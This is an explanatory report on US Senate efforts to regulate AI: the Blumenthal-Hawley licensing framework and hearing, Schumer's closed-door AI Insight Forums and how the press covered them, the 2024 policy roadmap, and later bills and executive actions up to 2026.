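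The framework is vaguer than Altman was about how licensing would work. It sets no threshold for "sophisticated", in computing power or capabilities, and no standard that a tested model must meet. It has no provision for revoking a licence, although a company that dropped its testing programme would presumably lose the right to one. It also doesn't specify whether a developer needs the licence before training a model or only before releasing it. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) took the stricter reading, that only licensed companies could work on models like GPT-4. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, thought key terms had to be defined before AI developers could be licensed properly.

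These are normal gaps in an outline, and Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023). Anna Lenhart, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, had a more basic doubt. She told WIRED it was "really refreshing" that the senators had not waited for a series of forums. But she was "a bit stuck on the licensing regime idea" because she could not see how one body would have all the knowledge needed to oversee AI in self-driving cars, health care and housing.

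### The September 12 hearing

Four days after publishing the framework, Blumenthal and Hawley presented it to Brad Smith of Microsoft, William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Blumenthal began by responding to colleagues who thought existing laws were enough. He said nobody thinks the country's rules on airline and drug safety make rules for cars or medical devices unnecessary.

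Smith was the framework's strongest supporter. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he calls licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" and compares it to a driving licence, since a company could not release its model or application until it had been licensed. In KUOW's *I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig*, he also draws a comparison with Boeing, which cannot sell a new plane to an airline until regulators certify that it is safe. Smith imagined the same requirement for a future "GPT-12". Both comparisons place the check just before release, much later than O'Keefe would have placed it.

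Smith also addressed Lenhart's problem, though nobody raised it by name. He wanted the new body to license the most advanced models and the riskiest applications, while every other regulator learned to assess AI in its own field. The FDA, for example, would still approve new drugs. This division of labour is sensible and leaves most of the work to Montgomery's existing agencies, but the government would have to find AI experts for a dozen agencies instead of one.

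Dally saw a much smaller role for licensing. He said high-risk sectors could face stricter licensing "when necessary", but that existing laws already covered many uses of AI. He dismissed uncontrollable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, as "science fiction". He also testified that no nation or company "controls a chokepoint to AI development".

If Dally was right, a purely American licence would achieve little, because developers could go elsewhere. Altman had taken nearly the opposite view in May, when he told Durbin he thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to work with, because of the chip supply chain, the small number of competitive processors and American power over the companies. Both men had an interest in the answer. OpenAI was already among the leading developers that licences would cover, while Nvidia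 sold the chips and would lose customers if governments restricted chip sales to control AI. The framework's export controls fit Altman's view, since they make sense only if American hardware is hard to replace.

Hartzog thought the debate was too timid. He said audits, assessments and certifications were necessary, but that companies turn them into box-checking exercises and carry on as before. He wanted Congress to impose duties of loyalty and care on AI companies, and to ban some practices outright, including emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric surveillance in public places. He argued that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a system should exist at all. This is a serious problem for the facial recognition part of the framework, because a company with the right paperwork would get a licence for a technology that Hartzog thought should be illegal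 in many settings.

Kennedy made the most accurate prediction of the afternoon. He said the Senate was "not nearly ready" to write a bill that "looks like somebody designed it on purpose", and expected baby steps. His own step, with the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz, was a bill under which consumers would be told when a "robot" had produced what they were seeing and who owned the robot.

Shepardson's short Reuters preview, as the radio station WHTC posted it, reported that the hearing would take place, that Smith and Dally (spelled "Daly") would testify, and that Musk and Zuckerberg would attend Schumer's forum the next day. It did not mention that two senators from opposing parties had just proposed a licence for models like GPT-4.

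### What survived

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of advanced AI would have to submit their systems for testing before deployment, to check whether people could use them as weapons or might lose control of them. Companies that did not comply would face penalties. The Department of Energy would also gather evidence to guide later regulation, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The bill keeps the second of Altman's three points, the safety tests, and gives the work to an existing department, as Montgomery might have preferred.

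Altman's third point, independent audits, appears in a House bill introduced by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would require large developers of the most advanced AI to undergo such audits and publish transparency reports. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as one part of the pair's draft Great American AI Act, which the newspaper considers the most serious bipartisan attempt so far at a comprehensive law.

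Neither bill is built around his first point, an agency that can refuse or revoke a licence. OpenAI's own policy blueprint of June 2026 proposed a federal evaluator that could not block a release. An executive order the same month called for companies to give the government early access to their top models voluntarily, and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in October 2026 that these actions amounted to a licensing system in practice. If so, the government can now stop a release, although Congress has never decided which models need approval or what tests they must pass.

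## What happened at Schumer's closed-door AI forums, and what came of them?

Schumer's first plan for AI, in April 2023, was more specific than anything his forums later produced, because it would have required independent testing of AI systems before release. Schumer built four "guardrails" on this rule, called Who, Where, How and Protect, according to Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*. The first three would inform users and the government, and the fourth was about aligning AI with American values. Shepardson reported the testing rule for Reuters but left out the guardrails, which were much vaguer.

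In June, Schumer presented a new plan, the SAFE Innovation Framework, to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democracy and elections) and explainability, meaning that users can find out why a system gave a particular answer. Schumer said innovation should be the "north star". The prepared text, which Senate Democrats published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, does not mention independent testing before release. Much of it consists of questions, such as how far the government should intervene and how to balance private and open AI systems.

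Schumer justified the forums by arguing that senators who question witnesses for five minutes each, on different issues, "simply won't be able to come up with the right policies". There were also political reasons for the forums. No single committee was responsible for AI, and most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, as DLA Piper's *Momentum builds for comprehensive bipartisan legislation on artificial intelligence* (2023) pointed out. Schumer therefore recruited two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and a Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, as co-hosts. He and Young had worked together on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidised American chipmaking, and Schumer saw it as a model.

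### The first forum

The September 13 forum had 22 speakers, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023). Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman, Bill Gates and the heads of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM attended. So did Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO labour federation, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, and Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of civil rights groups. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies algorithmic bias, was the only academic. Miller estimates that about 60 percent of the guests were public figures from well-known technology companies.

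Each speaker had three minutes to talk about a topic of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion, according to the AP report *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). More than 60 senators attended, but they could only listen, not ask questions.

In the day's most quoted moment, Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and "every single person" raised a hand, according to his remarks in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, confirmed the show of hands in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023), but she said it was everyone "on the panel". Schumer's phrase, "everyone in the room", could include the senators, many of them Republicans.

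The question was also easy to agree with. Arvind Krishna of IBM could raise his hand and still oppose licensing. His prepared remarks, which IBM gave NPR in advance, warned that licences would "inevitably favor large, well-funded incumbents".

### How Reuters' story changed during the day

Reuters began with a preview by Shepardson, which ThePrint ran in India as *Tech leaders Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai to join US senators for AI forum*. Shepardson calls the event a "closed-door forum" in the first sentence and mostly gives the guest list and background. By evening the story had become *Tech titans meet US lawmakers, Musk seeks 'referee' for AI* by Shepardson, Warburton and Stone (2023). Investing.com's copy is marked as first published at 5:04 a.m. and last updated at 7:18 p.m.

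At least two other versions appeared in between. The South China Morning Post ran Reuters' *Elon Musk says AI ‘referee’ needed after tech CEOs meet US lawmakers*, which opens with the meeting and includes Musk's remark in the third paragraph. The Reuters version on Euronews opens with Musk.

Reporters could not watch the session, so the source of each statement matters. Schumer's line about "building a foundation for bipartisan AI policy" came from his opening remarks, which his office released "as prepared for delivery" in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*. The South China Morning Post's version identifies the line as part of his opening remarks, but Euronews' version uses only "said".

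Zuckerberg's statement that it was "better that the standard is set by American companies" also came from his prepared remarks, according to Axios' *CEOs tell senators*. Reuters introduced it with "added", so a reader could easily think he had said it to reporters, as Musk did with his call for a referee. Rounds, Young and Cory Booker also spoke outside the session.

The only phrase in the final Reuters story that clearly comes from the discussion itself is "a double-edged sword," which Musk confirmed he had called AI during the forum. The sentence about "universal agreement" on the need for regulation is based on what senators told reporters afterwards. Reuters did not mention Schumer's question or the show of hands.

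The updates also cut Schumer's opening remarks, which made sense because they were stale by evening. But the final version lacks Hawley's criticism, which Euronews had carried, and does not indicate that the meeting was closed or that Reuters was kept outside. Investing.com and Malaysia's The Star made this worse by using a photograph of witnesses at the previous day's public hearing. The final story leaves Altman out of its list of guests, although he attended and the preview had listed him.

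The final version better covers what Congress would do next. Young thought committees would soon be ready to start considering legislation. Rounds was blunter: "Are we ready to go out and write legislation? Absolutely not."

### What the other reporters found out

Jalonick and O'Brien of the AP gave the fullest account of the discussion, because they asked people who attended. Musk and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt raised the danger AI poses to human existence, Zuckerberg discussed open-source models, and Krishna opposed the licences that other companies favoured. Raji said she tried to direct attention to harms already occurring. The AP reporters wrote that the executives "loosely endorsed" regulation, which is more accurate than "universal agreement".

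NPR reported less about what happened inside but more about the obstacles ahead. Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker of the House, had already said there was no need for an agency to regulate AI. Axios interviewed Schumer and reported that the senators had not been able to question the executives.

In a separate story that day, Kanishka Singh of Reuters reported Schumer's warning that "if you go too fast, you can ruin things", and that he thought the European Union had gone too fast. Singh also described the forum as closed. Axios (2023) has a longer version of the remark, in which Schumer says the EU "now" has to "pull back". Axios said this referred to changes in June that took account of generative AI. If so, it was an odd example of pulling back, since Singh reported that the draft would impose new requirements on systems like ChatGPT, such as disclosing AI-generated content.

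Schumer did want to move faster on one subject, deepfakes in the 2024 election, which he told reporters had "a quicker timetable maybe than some of the others". Singh's headline, that regulations "should not be rushed", fits his view of a comprehensive law better than his view of election rules.

### The dispute over closed doors

Hawley stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He did not see why Congress would invite "all the biggest monopolists in the world" to give it tips on helping them make more money "and then close it to the public". Euronews' version of the Reuters story lacks those last words but reports that he questioned the closed session. Hawley wanted the executives to testify in open hearings, like the ones he and Blumenthal had been holding.

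Warren attended but objected to the format as much as to the secrecy. "All of the senators are to sit there and ask no questions," she told reporters. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, put the combined wealth of the people in the room at $550 billion and found it hard to see how they could represent the broader public.

Schumer said in his defence that the subject was highly technical and the Senate needed to hear from experts, as it had for the CHIPS and Science Act (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). He also said that the participants had talked to each other "unvarnished". Raji thought the organisers had taken care to make the conversation "as balanced as it could be".

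Warren had much the better argument about senators having to keep quiet. Privacy may well have made people more candid, but the forum could have been private and still let senators ask questions. In May, Hirono's questions had made Altman clarify which systems should need a licence, and nobody could press him like that on September 13. The session was also less secret than it seemed, since Meta and IBM had given out their executives' prepared remarks. For later forums, Schumer's office published written statements, such as those in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, so the public could read the participants' positions but not how they answered one another.

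### The eight later forums

| Date (2023) | Subject | Guests included |
|---|---|---|
| October 24 | Innovation | Investors Marc Andreessen and John Doerr; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; Derrick Johnson of the NAACP |
| November 1 | Workforce | Economist Daron Acemoglu; Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United |
| November 1 | High-impact uses, such as health and finance | Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan; Hoan Ton-That of the facial recognition company Clearview AI |
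| November 8 | Elections and democracy | Michigan's secretary of state, Jocelyn Benson; Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law |
| November 8 | Privacy and liability | Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation; Bernard Kim of Match Group |
| November 29 | Transparency and copyright | Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; computer scientist Cynthia Rudin |
| December 6 | AI risk and "doomsday scenarios" | Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell; Jared Kaplan of Anthropic; Andrew Ng of AI Fund |
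| December 6 | National security | Eric Schmidt; Alex Karp of Palantir; Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union |

After September, the guest lists became more varied and the sessions got shorter. The second lasted three hours, half the time allotted for the first. Attendance by senators fell sharply. Miller lists only two senators besides the hosts who attended any part of the eighth forum, and five for the ninth. Congressional staff, who do much of the drafting, did come, but the plan had been to educate the senators themselves.

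Licensing came up again in October. Evan Smith, who runs Altana Technologies, told VentureBeat that the "most extreme positions" had included a federal agency to "regulate and license all things AI". He was glad to hear firm objections, because he did not want five or six companies to control the technology. In May, Marcus had given senators the same warning about regulatory capture.

Speakers disagreed more clearly at the elections forum. Hewitt described two activists who had made 85,000 robocalls in 2020, largely to Black Americans, to frighten them out of voting by mail. With AI, he said, they could have chosen their targets more precisely and used a clone of his own voice as a trusted messenger. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute replied, in effect, that the person was responsible for the offence, not the tool, and that existing laws already covered many such cases.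 The two activists had lost in court under existing law, which supports her argument. Hewitt worried that this law would be inadequate against an automated version of the scheme.

At the session on liability, many participants thought that Section 230 should not protect generative AI, as Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF disagreed. He compared a chatbot to a search engine, which also responds to a user's request with results based on other people's material. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology raised the harder problem of how to assign liability when one company supplies the training data, another the model and a third the application. He said most people in the room would hold liable whichever company was best placed to prevent the harm.

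Schumer opened the eighth forum by giving each of the 17 participants 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)", an estimate of the probability that AI will lead to catastrophe, and a matching "p(hope)". Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave a double-digit figure. Russell rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. He told Miller that several participants had answered zero, and that this "coincided almost perfectly" with having a financial interest in AI. Russell had strong views of his own, and outsiders cannot check his count without a transcript.

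The national security forum was the most one-sided. Of its 21 guests, two came from civil liberties groups and one from a union. The union leader, Matthew Biggs, objected when industry guests asked the government to "make big bets on AI". He wanted strict oversight of any spending and warned against throwing billions of dollars at something "we're not even sure about".

### The May 2024 roadmap

In late November, Schumer said that legislation would take "months, not days, not years". But in May 2024, he and his co-hosts released a policy roadmap, a list of recommendations to the Senate's committees. By then, more than 150 experts had taken part in the forums.

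The most specific recommendation from the four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, with defence spending on top. The figure came from the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. According to Schumer, "one person" at the first forum also said that $32 billion was needed. He did not name the speaker, but Schmidt, who was there, had chaired the commission.

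The roadmap was far more tentative on powerful models and did not propose licences or a new agency. The senators noted that participants had suggested rules based on computing power and rules based on use, and they encouraged committees to consider a system that "focuses on the capabilities of AI systems". Altman had also preferred a capability threshold in May 2023, but as a trigger for licensing. The senators wanted committees to explore "proxy metrics" where tests could not measure capabilities directly, and these would presumably include computing power.

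In April 2023, Schumer wanted to require independent tests of AI systems before release. The roadmap recommended that committees develop a framework specifying "what circumstances would warrant" requiring evaluation before deployment. It recommended that, in the meantime, companies not release systems that failed to meet industry standards.

In their roadmap, the senators treated high-risk uses much as IBM had recommended. They wrote that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws should apply to AI, that committees should look for gaps, and that regulators could impose "case-by-case requirements" for transparency, explanation and testing "if necessary". They also asked committees to consider whether any new liability standards were needed. They more firmly supported a comprehensive federal privacy law, which many participants in the November forum had wanted.

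Some objections raised in the forums apply directly to the roadmap. Biggs had asked for strict oversight of spending, but the roadmap gives much more detail about what to fund than about how to supervise the spending. Toomey had called for enforceable civil rights safeguards on national security uses of AI. The closest measure in the roadmap's national security chapter is a suggestion that committees assess whether to write parts of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy into law.

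The roadmap left all the drafting to committees, which had less than eight months before that Congress ended. Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, so Schumer could no longer decide which bills reached the floor. One of the roadmap's narrower ideas, considering legislation against nonconsensual intimate images and other harmful deepfakes, did lead to a law. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Congress has still not enacted the independent testing that Schumer proposed in April 2023.
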